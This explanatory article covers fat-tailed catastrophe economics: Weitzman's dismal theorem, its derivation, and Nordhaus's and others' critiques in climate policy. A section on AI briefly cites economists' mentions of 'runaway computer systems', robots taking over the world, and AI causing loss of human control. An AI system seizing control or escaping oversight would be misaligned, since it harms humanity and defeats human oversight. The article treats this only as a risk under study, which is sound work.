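# Fat-tailed catastrophe economics: from climate policy to AI

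## What is a fat tail, and why apply the idea to AI?

Fat-tailed catastrophe economics studies how much a society should give up now to reduce the probability or severity of a very large, very unlikely and poorly understood disaster. The Harvard climate economist Martin Weitzman made its central argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that a small chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis when nobody can say how bad the worst outcomes might be, or how likely. He took his definition of catastrophe from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who used the word for an event that people believe is very improbable, but whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem to break with everything before it. Other climate economists disputed Weitzman's argument for years. Since about 2023, some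 economists have asked similar questions about advanced artificial intelligence.

### Probability, utility and risk aversion

A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes of something uncertain and the chance of each. If you roll two dice, for example, the chance of a total of 7 is 6 in 36, and the chance of a 12 is 1 in 36. The tails are the far ends of the distribution, where the rare outcomes lie, and catastrophe economics is about the tail with the worst outcomes.

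Economists usually rank choices under uncertainty by expected utility. They give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it would be, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, and a walker rates a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so the walker should carry it. An unlikely outcome can also determine the best choice if it is bad enough. If the soaking would bring on a dangerous illness, and the walker rated it at −1,000, carrying the umbrella would be the better choice even if the chance of rain were only 1 percent.

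The harm from an economic loss depends on how poor it leaves people, because each further unit of consumption (the goods and services people use) adds less to utility than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. An extra $1,000 a year buys food and heating for someone living on $5,000 but changes little for someone living on $200,000. Relative risk aversion, written η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer. In the standard formula, the value of one more unit at consumption level c is proportional to c^(−η). With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and cutting it to a tenth makes it a hundred times as valuable.

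The same number also measures aversion to risk. A person with η = 2 would be indifferent between a certain 20 percent cut in her consumption and an even chance of doubling or halving it, even though the gamble would raise her consumption by 25 percent on average. When η is 1 or more, utility in this formula falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and much of the later dispute is about whether that makes sense for a whole society.

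### Thin tails and fat tails

Earthquake sizes have a fat-tailed distribution, unlike human heights, which have a thin-tailed one. The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than any measured there before, and Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* compared it to a woman 20 feet tall.

A tail is thin if the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially or faster, so that each equal step outward divides the probability by at least some fixed factor. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the standard example. A tail is fat if the probability falls more slowly than that. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which each doubling of the outcome divides the probability by a fixed factor.

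Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how much the choice between a fat and a thin tail can change the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. His example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude values well above that range. Weitzman set a Pareto curve, which has a fat tail, and a normal curve, which has a thin one, to give the same 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. He then calculated the probabilities each curve gives for higher values.

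| Climate sensitivity of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 3 in 10 billion |

At 10°C the fat-tailed probability is about 20,000 times the thin-tailed one. In the Pareto column, the chance of exceeding s degrees is 0.5 × (3/s)^a, where a is the Pareto exponent. A smaller a means a fatter tail. In Weitzman's example a is close to 3, so the probability falls by a factor of about eight from 3 to 6°C and again from 6 to 12°C. On the normal curve it falls by a factor of 25 from 3 to 6°C and more than 60 million from 6 to 12°C.

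Weitzman described this exercise as little more than speculation, meant to show that a seemingly casual choice of curve can decide the result. He had some reason to lean towards the Pareto curve. Across 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the median estimate of the value with only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded was 6.4°C, close to what the Pareto curve gives. But a thin-tailed curve with a wide spread can also give a high value at that point. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) knew of no study that had tested whether the published estimates have fat or thin tails.

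Where there are more data, past records offer a rough test of whether a tail is fat. A new record in the 100-metre sprint is usually close to the old one, which suggests a thin tail. In a fat-tailed series, the next record may be far beyond the last. Conte and Kelly found both patterns in hurricanes. The most intense hurricane on record, measured by central pressure, beat the previous record by about 1 percent. But the best-fitting normal curve for US hurricane damage puts only one storm in a hundred above $31.1 billion, and three of the 71 most recent storms up to 2017 exceeded that. So losses can have a fat tail even when the physical quantity that causes them has a thin one.

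Nordhaus (2010) observed in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that fat tails have no generally accepted definition. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, is a borderline case because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. Weitzman counted it as fat-tailed in 2009, whereas Conte and Kelly reserve the term for tails that eventually behave like a Pareto distribution.

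Even with a fat tail, the worst outcomes dominate the expected loss only if damage grows fast enough to outweigh their falling probability. Weitzman described this as a race between the two. Suppose that each doubling of severity divides the probability by eight. If the harm only quadruples each time, each further doubling adds less to the expected loss than the last, and an analyst can safely ignore outcomes beyond some point. If the harm grows sixteenfold, each doubling adds more than the last, and the estimate depends on where the analyst cuts off the calculation.

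### Climate models before 2009

William Nordhaus, who became one of Weitzman's main critics, had done more than anyone to shape the models at issue. He taught at Yale, received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026. His Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, or DICE, is an integrated assessment model, a set of equations that links economic growth to a simple representation of the climate so that users can weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The economist Robert Stavins attributed part of its influence to Nordhaus's decision to make the code public from the start, in Resources for the Future's *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*. The Obama and Biden administrations both used the model to make policy.

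Most analyses of this kind recommended modest cuts in emissions at first and tighter controls in later decades. Nordhaus later called this stance relatively relaxed. Weitzman noted that the recommended paths typically let carbon dioxide stabilize near 700 parts per million, though it had stayed below 300 for the previous 800,000 years.

Extremes had little effect on these results, partly because of how modellers handled uncertainty. Weitzman wrote in 2009 that most of them treated their central forecast of damage as if it were certain, then varied a few parameters to see what changed. The few who built uncertainty into the model itself chose thin-tailed distributions, often cut off at an arbitrary point.

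The damage function mattered at least as much. This is the equation that turns degrees of warming into lost output, and the usual choice was quadratic, built on the square of the temperature rise. In the version of DICE that Nordhaus published in 2008, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is

0.002388 T² / (1 + 0.002388 T²).

That comes to 1 percent of output at 2°C, 4 percent at 4°C and 8 percent at 6°C. At 10°C, which Weitzman considered an extreme threat to civilisation, the loss is only 19 percent. He calculated that if this loss came after two centuries of 2 percent annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9 percent a year. With damage that mild, even a fat-tailed distribution of temperatures makes almost no difference to the recommended policy.

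Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had meant the function for low temperatures and had never intended anyone to extend it so far. Nordhaus told The Week, for its article *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, that the quadratic form fitted the available estimates better than a linear or higher-order one. But by his own account in 2010, those estimates generally stopped at about 2.5°C of warming. A good fit over that range is weak evidence about damage at 10°C, and no better evidence existed.

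Because the equation shrinks output by a percentage, it also implies that a rich enough society can always make up for a hotter planet with more consumption. Weitzman thought this assumption was reasonable if the main effects were more expensive food and more air conditioning, but much less reasonable for losses of health or species. When modellers instead subtracted the harm directly from welfare, treating it as something wealth cannot easily replace, the optimal emissions cuts in DICE were much deeper, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

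### AI in the original texts

Both men briefly mentioned disasters caused by intelligent machines in their papers on extreme risks. Weitzman's 2009 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the cap on possible losses is lifted, a result he called the dismal theorem. He then compared warming with perhaps half a dozen other "nightmare scenarios", including biotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and said each might deserve a similar analysis. He did not think any of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but conceded that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

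He saw reasons to be less worried about two other risks. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, which gives reason to doubt that genetically modified crops would overrun wild species. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a large asteroid impact very low, thousands of times lower than his rough figure for a climate cataclysm. He saw neither kind of reassurance for greenhouse gases, because they had never entered the atmosphere so fast in such large amounts.

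He gave no argument about computers. His test is how much people know in advance and how much relevant experience they have, and on both counts a machine more capable than its makers looks closer to the climate case than to the asteroid case.

He returned to the subject six years later with his former student Gernot Wagner. In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) listed "robots" among the dangers that could wipe out civilisation as we know it. They granted that each danger might have its own fat tail. But they judged the probability of robots reproducing and taking over the world to be "very, very small", and their only stated reason was that it had never happened before. This reason is weak, and odd coming from Weitzman, who in 2009 had treated the lack of precedent as grounds for worry about the climate.

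Nordhaus concluded in 2010 that the evidence did not show that the theorem applies to climate change. He still thought economists should watch for cases elsewhere where it does, and his examples included earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

An AI catastrophe usually means an event in which advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, kills a large part of humanity, causes its extinction or permanently deprives it of control over its future. Economists began studying the subject seriously after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a public statement in May 2023 in which the heads of leading AI companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Charles Jones of Stanford, for instance, has estimated how much a society should spend to reduce that risk.

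Much of this newer work does not use Weitzman's theorem, and it is not obvious that the theorem applies to AI. His case for climate policy rests on four claims: that nobody can set a firm upper limit on the loss, that the probability of the worst outcomes cannot be reliably estimated from experience, that people value their last units of consumption highly enough for those outcomes to dominate the expected loss, and that acting now would make those outcomes less likely. Economists have disputed all four for the climate, and it is unclear which of them hold for AI.

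## How does the dismal theorem work?

The dismal theorem concerns how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Weitzman used this amount as a general measure of how much people today lose from uncertainty about the future. He reported that other measures, such as willingness to pay to avoid the uncertainty, give similar results. The main steps of the derivation use only powers, exponentials and one idea from statistics.

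### The price of one sure unit

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is set at 1, and C is future consumption after all damage from climate change. An extra unit at consumption level C is worth C^(−η), so its value today is

M = β · C^(−η),

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount people apply to the future simply because it comes later. With η = 2 and β = 1, a future unit is worth 10,000 present ones if people will have only a hundredth of today's consumption.

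Nobody knows C in advance, so the price is an average of M over all possible values of C, weighted by their probabilities. Economists write such an average as E[M]. The algebra is easier with the natural logarithm of consumption, Y = ln C, which is zero if consumption stays at today's level, positive if it grows and negative if it shrinks. Since C = exp(Y), meaning 2.718 raised to the power Y, the price becomes

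E[M] = β · E[exp(−ηY)].

Suppose that Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and that people know its standard deviation, or spread, s. A standard formula then gives

E[M] = β · exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

This is finite for any s, but rises steeply with s. Take η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 4, which corresponds to a central forecast that people will be 55 times as rich as today. If that forecast were certain, a future unit would be worth about 1/3,000 of a present one. With s = 1 it is worth about 1/400, with s = 2 exactly 1, and with s = 3 about 22,000. So even without a fat tail, the answer depends heavily on s, which economists would have to estimate.

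### Learning the spread from data

In the theorem, people do not know s and have to infer it. Weitzman meant s as an abstract version of a multiplier such as climate sensitivity. Not knowing s is structural uncertainty, because people are unsure about the process itself as well as which outcome it will produce.

He assumed that they have seen n independent past values of Y. No such record exists for climate catastrophes, and he suggested thinking of each value, very abstractly, as the finding of one scientific or economic study.

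Bayesian statistics combines data with earlier beliefs. It gives each possible value of s a starting weight, called the prior, and multiplies it by how probable the data would be if that value were correct. The result, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, is the posterior.

Weitzman chose the prior s^(−k), so doubling s divides the starting weight by 2^k. He treated k as a crude measure of prior knowledge, since a larger k puts less weight on large spreads. He defended the power form by arguing that a decision should not depend on the unit of measurement, a condition that other forms fail. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), an earlier version of the paper, starts with an example that uses k = 1, the usual textbook choice for someone with no prior knowledge of the spread.

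The data add a second power of s. A bell curve that is twice as wide is half as tall, so when s is very large, the height of the curve at any one observation is proportional to 1/s. For n observations the heights multiply to s^(−n). The posterior weight on large values of s therefore falls as

s^(−k) × s^(−n) = s^(−(n+k)).

With n + k = 10, doubling s cuts the weight by a factor of 1,024. More data make the weight fall faster, but for any finite n it still falls as a power of s, not exponentially.

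To forecast the next value of Y, people average the bell curves for all possible values of s, using the posterior weights. This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Here it has the shape of Student's t-distribution, a standard curve in statistics:

f(y) is proportional to [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where v is the variance of the observed data. Near the centre the curve looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far from the centre it falls as |y|^(−(n+k)), which is a fat tail. Weitzman gave this distribution n + k degrees of freedom, the number that fixes the shape of a t-distribution. By the textbook count it is n + k − 1, which is also the Pareto exponent a of the tail, but the difference does not affect the argument.

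The change barely affects the probabilities of ordinary outcomes but greatly raises those of extreme ones. Suppose people have nine observations with k = 1, their central forecast is no change in consumption, and the observed spread is 0.5. If they were sure that the true spread was 0.5, the chance of consumption falling below 1 percent of today's level would be about 1 in 10^20. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread raises that chance to about 3.5 in a million.

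### Probability against marginal utility

The price E[M] is the value of an extra unit in each outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, summed over all outcomes. In the bad tail, the value grows as exp(η|y|) and the probability falls as |y|^(−(n+k)). The table shows the value and the probability when η = 2 and n + k = 10. It leaves out constant factors and applies only well outside the range of the data.

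| \|y\| | Consumption, as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit, exp(2\|y\|) | Probability term, \|y\|^(−10) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/7 | 55 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 1/150 | 22,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 490 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.049 |
| 20 | 1/490 million | 2.4 × 10^17 | 1 in 10 trillion | 23,000 |

At first the probability falls faster than the value rises, and an analyst who stopped at |y| = 5 would conclude that the tail hardly matters. The product is lowest at |y| = (n + k)/η, which is 5 here. Beyond that point it grows without limit. Doubling |y| divides the probability term by 1,024 however far out one starts, but it squares the value of an extra unit, and squaring eventually beats division by any fixed number. The sum over all outcomes is therefore infinite:

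E[M] = +∞.

A bell curve with a known spread s keeps the expectation finite because its tail falls as exp(−y²/2s²), which eventually shrinks faster than exp(η|y|) grows. Weitzman found it startling that thousands of economic studies use this finite formula, yet the expectation becomes infinite merely by treating s as estimated from data.

The power law here applies to ln C, and each equal step down in ln C divides consumption by a constant factor. A tail that falls fairly fast in ln C therefore still leaves a great deal of probability on consumption levels close to zero. This is true even with a Pareto exponent of 9, which would make a fairly thin fat tail for temperature, where Weitzman's own illustration used about 3.

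The economist John Geweke found this problem before Weitzman and published the example with the bell curve and the t-distribution in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, the standard assumption that η is the same at every level of consumption. Geweke concluded that under this assumption, a change in the distribution or in prior information can mean that expected utility no longer exists. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) points out that statistical tests often cannot distinguish the competing distributions. The data may therefore not be enough to determine whether the answer is finite.

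Economists have looked for ways around the problem. Ñíguez and colleagues proposed a flexible family of distributions that can fit heavy-tailed data while keeping expected utility finite. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) instead derives conditions on the utility function that keep expected utility finite even with heavy tails.

### The consumption floor

An infinite price gives no guidance, so Weitzman put a lower limit on consumption. He called it D, for death, because he treated anything below it as equivalent to dying. To avoid picking D arbitrarily, he tied it to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or from the extra wages they accept to slightly increase it.

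Weitzman's value-of-survival parameter λ is the amount of consumption people would give up per unit of extinction risk, in multiples of present consumption. If λ = 100, they would give up about 1 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. He took 100 as a rough figure for an individual life. For civilisation, or for life on Earth, he presumed λ was much higher and used 1,000 as an example. He doubted that anyone could estimate the figure to better than about a factor of ten.

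The link between λ and D takes three lines. Set the utility of death at zero, so that the utility of consuming C is

U(C) = (D^(1−η) − C^(1−η)) / (η − 1).

Someone who consumes 1 and faces a small extra risk q of death expects to lose q · U(1). At C = 1 an extra unit of consumption adds utility at a rate of 1, so extra consumption of λq makes up for the risk if λ = U(1). Solving for D gives

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

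With η = 2, the formula becomes D = 1/(1 + λ), so the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption when λ = 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ = 1,000. The general formula allows arbitrarily large values of λ only if η is greater than 1. In his 2007 version, Weitzman took the high values that people place on their own lives as evidence that η exceeds 1.

The utility function is essentially the one that Robert Hall and Charles Jones used in 2007 to explain the growth of health spending. Jones later worked on AI risk.

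A large λ has large effects even without a fat tail. Weitzman considered a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe with λ = 1,000 and η = 2. Utility today is 1,000, so the risk lowers expected utility by 0.5 percent, or 5. Cutting consumption to a sixth of its present level also lowers utility by 5, so people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. The calculation uses one probability and one fixed loss, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

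### The theorem as a limit

With the floor in place, M can never exceed β · D^(−η), so the price is always finite. The theorem describes what happens to it as the floor drops towards zero:

for any given n and k, E[M | λ] → +∞ as λ → ∞.

The expression E[M | λ] is the price when the value-of-survival parameter is λ. The example with nine observations illustrates the limit numerically, again with η = 2, β = 1 and an observed spread of 0.5.

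| λ | Floor D, as a share of today's consumption | Price of one sure future unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,001 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 1/100,001 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,001 | 400 |

If people knew that the spread was 0.5, the price would be about 1.65 in every row. Uncertainty about the spread raises the price by a third when λ = 100, and increasing λ to 1,000 adds little more. The tail dominates the price only when λ reaches the tens of thousands.

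The earlier table shows why. With λ = 100, the floor lies at |y| = 4.6, just short of the point where the product of value and probability stops falling and starts to rise. The explosion does occur, but in this example it happens near or below a level of consumption that Weitzman equated with death in his first estimate.

When people know less, with n + k = 4, the product starts rising at |y| = 2, where they still have a seventh of today's consumption. By the floor for λ = 100, the product has grown more than sixfold. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how large λ is relative to the amount of knowledge, n + k, as Weitzman himself said. Economists still disagree about how large λ should be.

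For any fixed λ, however large, the price settles at its true value as n grows, because with enough data, consumption near the floor is too improbable to matter. But no n is large enough for every λ at once, since for any fixed n, some λ is large enough to make the price as high as one likes. With n + k = 100, the product starts to rise only at |y| = 50, and reaching that point would require a λ above 10^21.

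The price converges for each λ separately, but no single amount of data is enough for all of them, which mathematicians call pointwise but not uniform convergence. This mattered to Weitzman because he thought nobody could say with confidence what λ is. If an analyst cuts off the tail at some level of loss, a critic can always ask what would happen with a lower cut-off. If the tail is thin and known, the analyst can answer that the result would hardly change.

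Weitzman's proof allows almost any shape of distribution for Y, not just a bell curve, provided that its spread s is unknown. The distribution may even have a lowest possible value, as long as that value falls when s rises. An outcome one spread below the average then lowers ln C by s, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth about exp(ηs), while the weight on such a large s shrinks only as s^(−(n+k)).

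For a rigorous version, he relied on Michael Schwarz's 1999 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Decision Making Under Extreme Uncertainty*, which proved that the posterior predictive distribution always has a power-law tail of order n + k. Estimating an unknown spread from limited data produces a fat tail, so nobody needs to assume one.

The price stays finite as λ grows if the prior weight on large values of s falls faster than any power of s. Weitzman accepted this but replied that the price could still be huge and would depend on how fast the analyst assumed the weight falls. His reply is fair if nobody has grounds for choosing one prior over another, but it is much weaker where physics or experience limits s.

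### What Weitzman took the theorem to mean

Economists can remove the infinity by capping the loss, cutting off the distribution or changing the utility function, as Weitzman did with his own floor. The result is then a large number that depends on the cap. Weitzman thought economists had little basis for choosing the cap, and he considered this problem more important than the infinity itself.

Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations in which the possible loss is effectively unlimited. He argued that economists who leave out the bad tail in such situations should have to explain why it does not matter. He also thought the theorem made the long dispute over discount rates secondary, because any discount factor β above zero, however small, multiplies a price that has no upper limit.

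The principle has limited scope. A fat tail matters much less when a danger threatens only part of what a person or a society owns, because the loss cannot exceed that part. Even when everything could be lost, Weitzman wanted economists to apply the principle case by case, under what he called a "rule of reason", according to how much they know from data (n) and from theory (k) and how much is at stake (λ). The sum n + k is fairly high for the crops and asteroids that worried him less, and low for climate change. Whether theory can supply k for AI is disputed.

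Weitzman reported that if damage rises steeply enough with temperature, the willingness to pay to avoid fat-tailed uncertainty approaches 100 percent of consumption as λ grows. He immediately added that this does not mean society should spend 100 percent of its consumption on climate change. In the 2007 version, he asked whether, by such logic, people should have given up the industrial revolution because of the greenhouse gases it produced. He said that he did not know the full answers to such questions and did not think anyone else did.

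Weitzman didn't want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem, or to treat λ as just another number to look up and plug in. He was confident in advising more caution about emissions, but he could not say how much more.

His practical proposals were more modest. Economists often test their models by running them many times with randomly drawn inputs, and he pointed out that nearly all such runs will miss the extreme outcomes that dominate the average. He asked modellers to sample those outcomes deliberately, including losses of 99 percent of consumption or more. He also wanted researchers to spend less effort refining central forecasts and more on finding out how fat the tail is and what could thin it quickly in an emergency, such as geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet.

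Critics soon questioned the assumptions about utility, priors and the price itself. Weitzman replied to the most prominent critic in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form, which he called "somewhat arbitrary", and he expected other formal versions to have roughly similar implications. That makes the case for precaution less dependent on the proof, but it also means that the proof alone cannot establish it.

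## What did critics in climate economics show?

Nordhaus (2009) published *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* a month before the theorem itself appeared in print. He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman replied in March 2009, and a year later Nordhaus added a test on historical data. Other economists put fat-tailed distributions into climate models to see whether the tail would dominate the results. The dispute was about whether utility should have a lower limit, about the probabilities, and about how much a policymaker can learn from a theorem that includes no policy.

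### How fat the tail has to be

Nordhaus used the term tail dominance for problems in which rare outcomes determine the answer. His example was a rule on how close to a geological fault people may build. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance a year and choose a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis with earthquakes down to 0.1 percent a year, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance rises but eventually levels off, tail dominance is weak, and a best rule exists even though the tail affects it. If the distance goes to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and never levels off, tail dominance is strong and there is no best rule, as in the dismal theorem.

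An extra unit of consumption can have a finite expected value even when the distribution of consumption has a fat tail. Nordhaus showed this in a simpler model than Weitzman's, in which consumption itself, rather than its logarithm, has a power-law tail. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^p. An extra unit at level c is worth c^(−η), so each level adds an amount proportional to c^(p−η) to the expected value. The sum of these amounts down to c = 0 is finite whenever η < p + 1. Nordhaus took p to be the Pareto exponent a, so the condition becomes η < a + 1. In Weitzman's model, the tail of consumption is fatter than any power law, so the expected value is infinite for every positive η.

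Nordhaus then estimated how fat the tail of real economic disasters is. He calculated the change in output per person over every ten-year period from 1950 to 2007 in 188 countries, which gave 6,543 overlapping observations. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of them, and the average fall in those cases was 30 percent. Wars and the oil market caused most of the worst cases. The table gives his estimates of a, with the value of η that would make the expected value of an extra unit infinite.

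| Sample | Estimated a | η needed, by Nordhaus's condition | η needed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All falls above 15 percent, 188 countries | 4.22 | 5.22 | 4.22 |
| Falls above 70 percent, 188 countries | 2.36 | 3.36 | 2.36 |
| The 30 largest falls over periods of 5 to 25 years | 2.31 | 3.31 | 2.31 |
| The 50 largest falls in 24 relatively developed countries | 3.87 | 4.87 | 3.87 |

The last column corrects a slip. The exponents Nordhaus estimated describe the chance of a fall beyond a given size. If the chance that consumption drops below c is proportional to c^a, the density is proportional to c^(a−1), so p equals a − 1 and the condition becomes η < a. The condition η < a + 1 applies to expected utility, but not to the value of an extra unit of consumption.

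Nordhaus concluded that strong tail dominance would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe. For the full sample he is right even after the correction, since the 2007 version of DICE used η = 2. For the largest disasters, the estimates of 2.36 and 2.31 are only slightly above that value, and their standard errors are 0.75 and 0.43. Nordhaus noted that overlapping periods make the standard errors for the 188 countries too small. The most extreme observations also come from Liberia alone, where output per person fell by 89 percent between 1984 and 1994.

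Weitzman had already offered a general answer to this kind of test, arguing that past data mostly help estimate the middle of a distribution because extreme events are too rare for us to estimate their frequency from experience. The countries in the sample could also trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, which was not in disaster. No one outside could help after a global catastrophe, so national records may understate how severe the worst global outcomes could be.

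### Upper limits on warming

The infinity disappears if temperature cannot rise beyond some limit, and a limit must exist because the Sun supplies a finite amount of energy. Conte and Kelly report that in 2010 Christopher Costello and colleagues calculated the willingness to pay to eliminate all climate damage, using limits from 20°C to 50°C. It stayed between 3 and 5 percent of consumption, so the exact limit hardly mattered.

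That result depends on the assumption that 11°C of warming costs only 20 percent of output. Weitzman thought that 10 to 20°C of warming might destroy the planet as we know it. With higher damage, higher risk aversion and a limit of 45°C, the same model gives a willingness to pay of about 10 percent of output. Conte and Kelly compared this with the cost of a carbon-free economy, which is 7.4 percent of world output in a later version of DICE. If society should pay at least that much, a finite willingness to pay leads to the same policy as an infinite one, which is zero emissions.

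Nordhaus proposed a much lower limit, based on an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica that records carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, but the influence runs both ways: carbon dioxide warms the planet, and warming releases more carbon dioxide. Suppose temperature rises by b for each unit of the logarithm of carbon dioxide, and that logarithm rises by g for each degree of warming. Random shocks with variances V₁ and V₂ also hit temperature and carbon dioxide respectively. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide then gives

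b + g V₁ (1 − bg) / (V₂ + g² V₁).

The second term is positive when bg is below 1, as it must be for the climate to be stable. The regression therefore overstates the true effect b, so its result is an upper limit. Nordhaus obtained 12.95°C per doubling of carbon dioxide at Vostok. He divided this by 1.2 because polar regions warm more than the global average, which left 10.8°C. He suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

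This is a clever use of the data, but it assumes that a much hotter world would respond to carbon dioxide as the ice-age climate did. Weitzman quoted climate scientists who doubt this because, once the world has warmed by 4°C, conditions would be so unlike anything observable that it would be hard to say where the warming would stop.

A limit on temperature also does not keep the economic loss tolerable. Dietz (2011) calculated in *High impact, low probability* that, under a steep damage function, damage would equal all of world consumption at about 8.5°C, well below Nordhaus's cut-off. Weitzman's answer that any such limit makes the finite result depend on the cap therefore still applies. He repeated it in 2013, after softening other views.

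### Combining separate studies

Weitzman based his estimate of the tail on the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007. Each study gave a 95th percentile, a value that climate sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding. He averaged these values and treated the result, about 7°C, as the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity.

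Nordhaus objected that averaging percentiles discards information. In his example, two researchers estimate the mean of a standard bell curve, one from 10 independent draws and the other from 10,000. He put the 95th percentile of the estimated mean at 0.699 for the small sample and 0.01956 for the large one, which average to 0.359. Pooling all 10,010 draws gives 0.01955, so the average is about 18 times too high. One of the 22 climate studies reported a 95th percentile of infinity, and including it would have made Weitzman's average infinite too.

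Weitzman conceded that Nordhaus had "a valid point" in principle. But he thought most climate scientists saw the studies as different models using different methods, rather than as repeated observations from one correct model. If so, averaging their distributions is a defensible way to express doubt about which model is right. He added that even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of exceeding 6.4°C from 5 percent to 2 percent, he would still find a 2 percent chance disturbing.

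Pooling works best when the studies use independent evidence about the same quantity, because the combined estimate is more precise than any single one. The other method is better when studies share data or assumptions, since pooling would count the same evidence several times and make the tail look too thin. The 22 studies probably shared some of their data and assumptions, but not all.

Weitzman had also widened the tail to allow for slow feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost. He assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus saw no empirical basis for this step. Weitzman pointed to three published studies but admitted that his calculations were extraordinarily crude.

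Nordhaus's broader objection to Weitzman's statistics was that scientists had learned about climate sensitivity mainly from physics, not by drawing samples from a bell curve of unknown width, so there was little reason to expect the t-distribution that the sampling model produces. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but physics can also produce a fat tail, as Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker described in 2007. Warming causes feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes a darker surface, and these cause more warming. If feedbacks add a fraction f of a degree for each degree of warming, the total is the initial warming divided by 1 − f. With 1.2°C of initial warming, f = 0.6 gives 3°C, f = 0.8 gives 6°C and f = 0.9 gives 12°C. Thin-tailed uncertainty about f therefore produces fat-tailed uncertainty about temperature.

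### A theorem with no policy in it

The dismal theorem is about the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, but no climate policy can deliver such a unit. Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem therefore contains no cost-benefit analysis. A choice between policies depends on how much each one changes the outcome. Suppose asteroid impacts had a tail fat enough to make the expected loss infinite, but no available policy could prevent the worst of them. The tail would then be irrelevant to the choice, because the loss would be the same under every policy.

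Other economists have since added policies to the model, and Conte and Kelly survey the results. Larry Karp argued in 2009 that if people could send a guaranteed amount of consumption to the future, future consumption could no longer fall to zero. The value of sending another unit would then be finite, and society would never send more than half of what it has. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange extended the argument in 2014 to transfers that may fail. If the transfer is reliable enough in the bad outcomes, sending a limited amount is best. As the transfer becomes less reliable, the best amount rises until it equals everything society has.

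Cutting emissions prevents more damage when climate sensitivity is high, so it thins the tail. In Antony Millner's 2013 model, society should cut emissions at least until the willingness to pay becomes finite. A small effort is enough if the cuts thin the tail effectively. If they thin it only slightly, the willingness to pay can remain infinite, so a policy with a weak effect on the tail may seem to justify unlimited spending, even though a policy with no effect on it is worth nothing.

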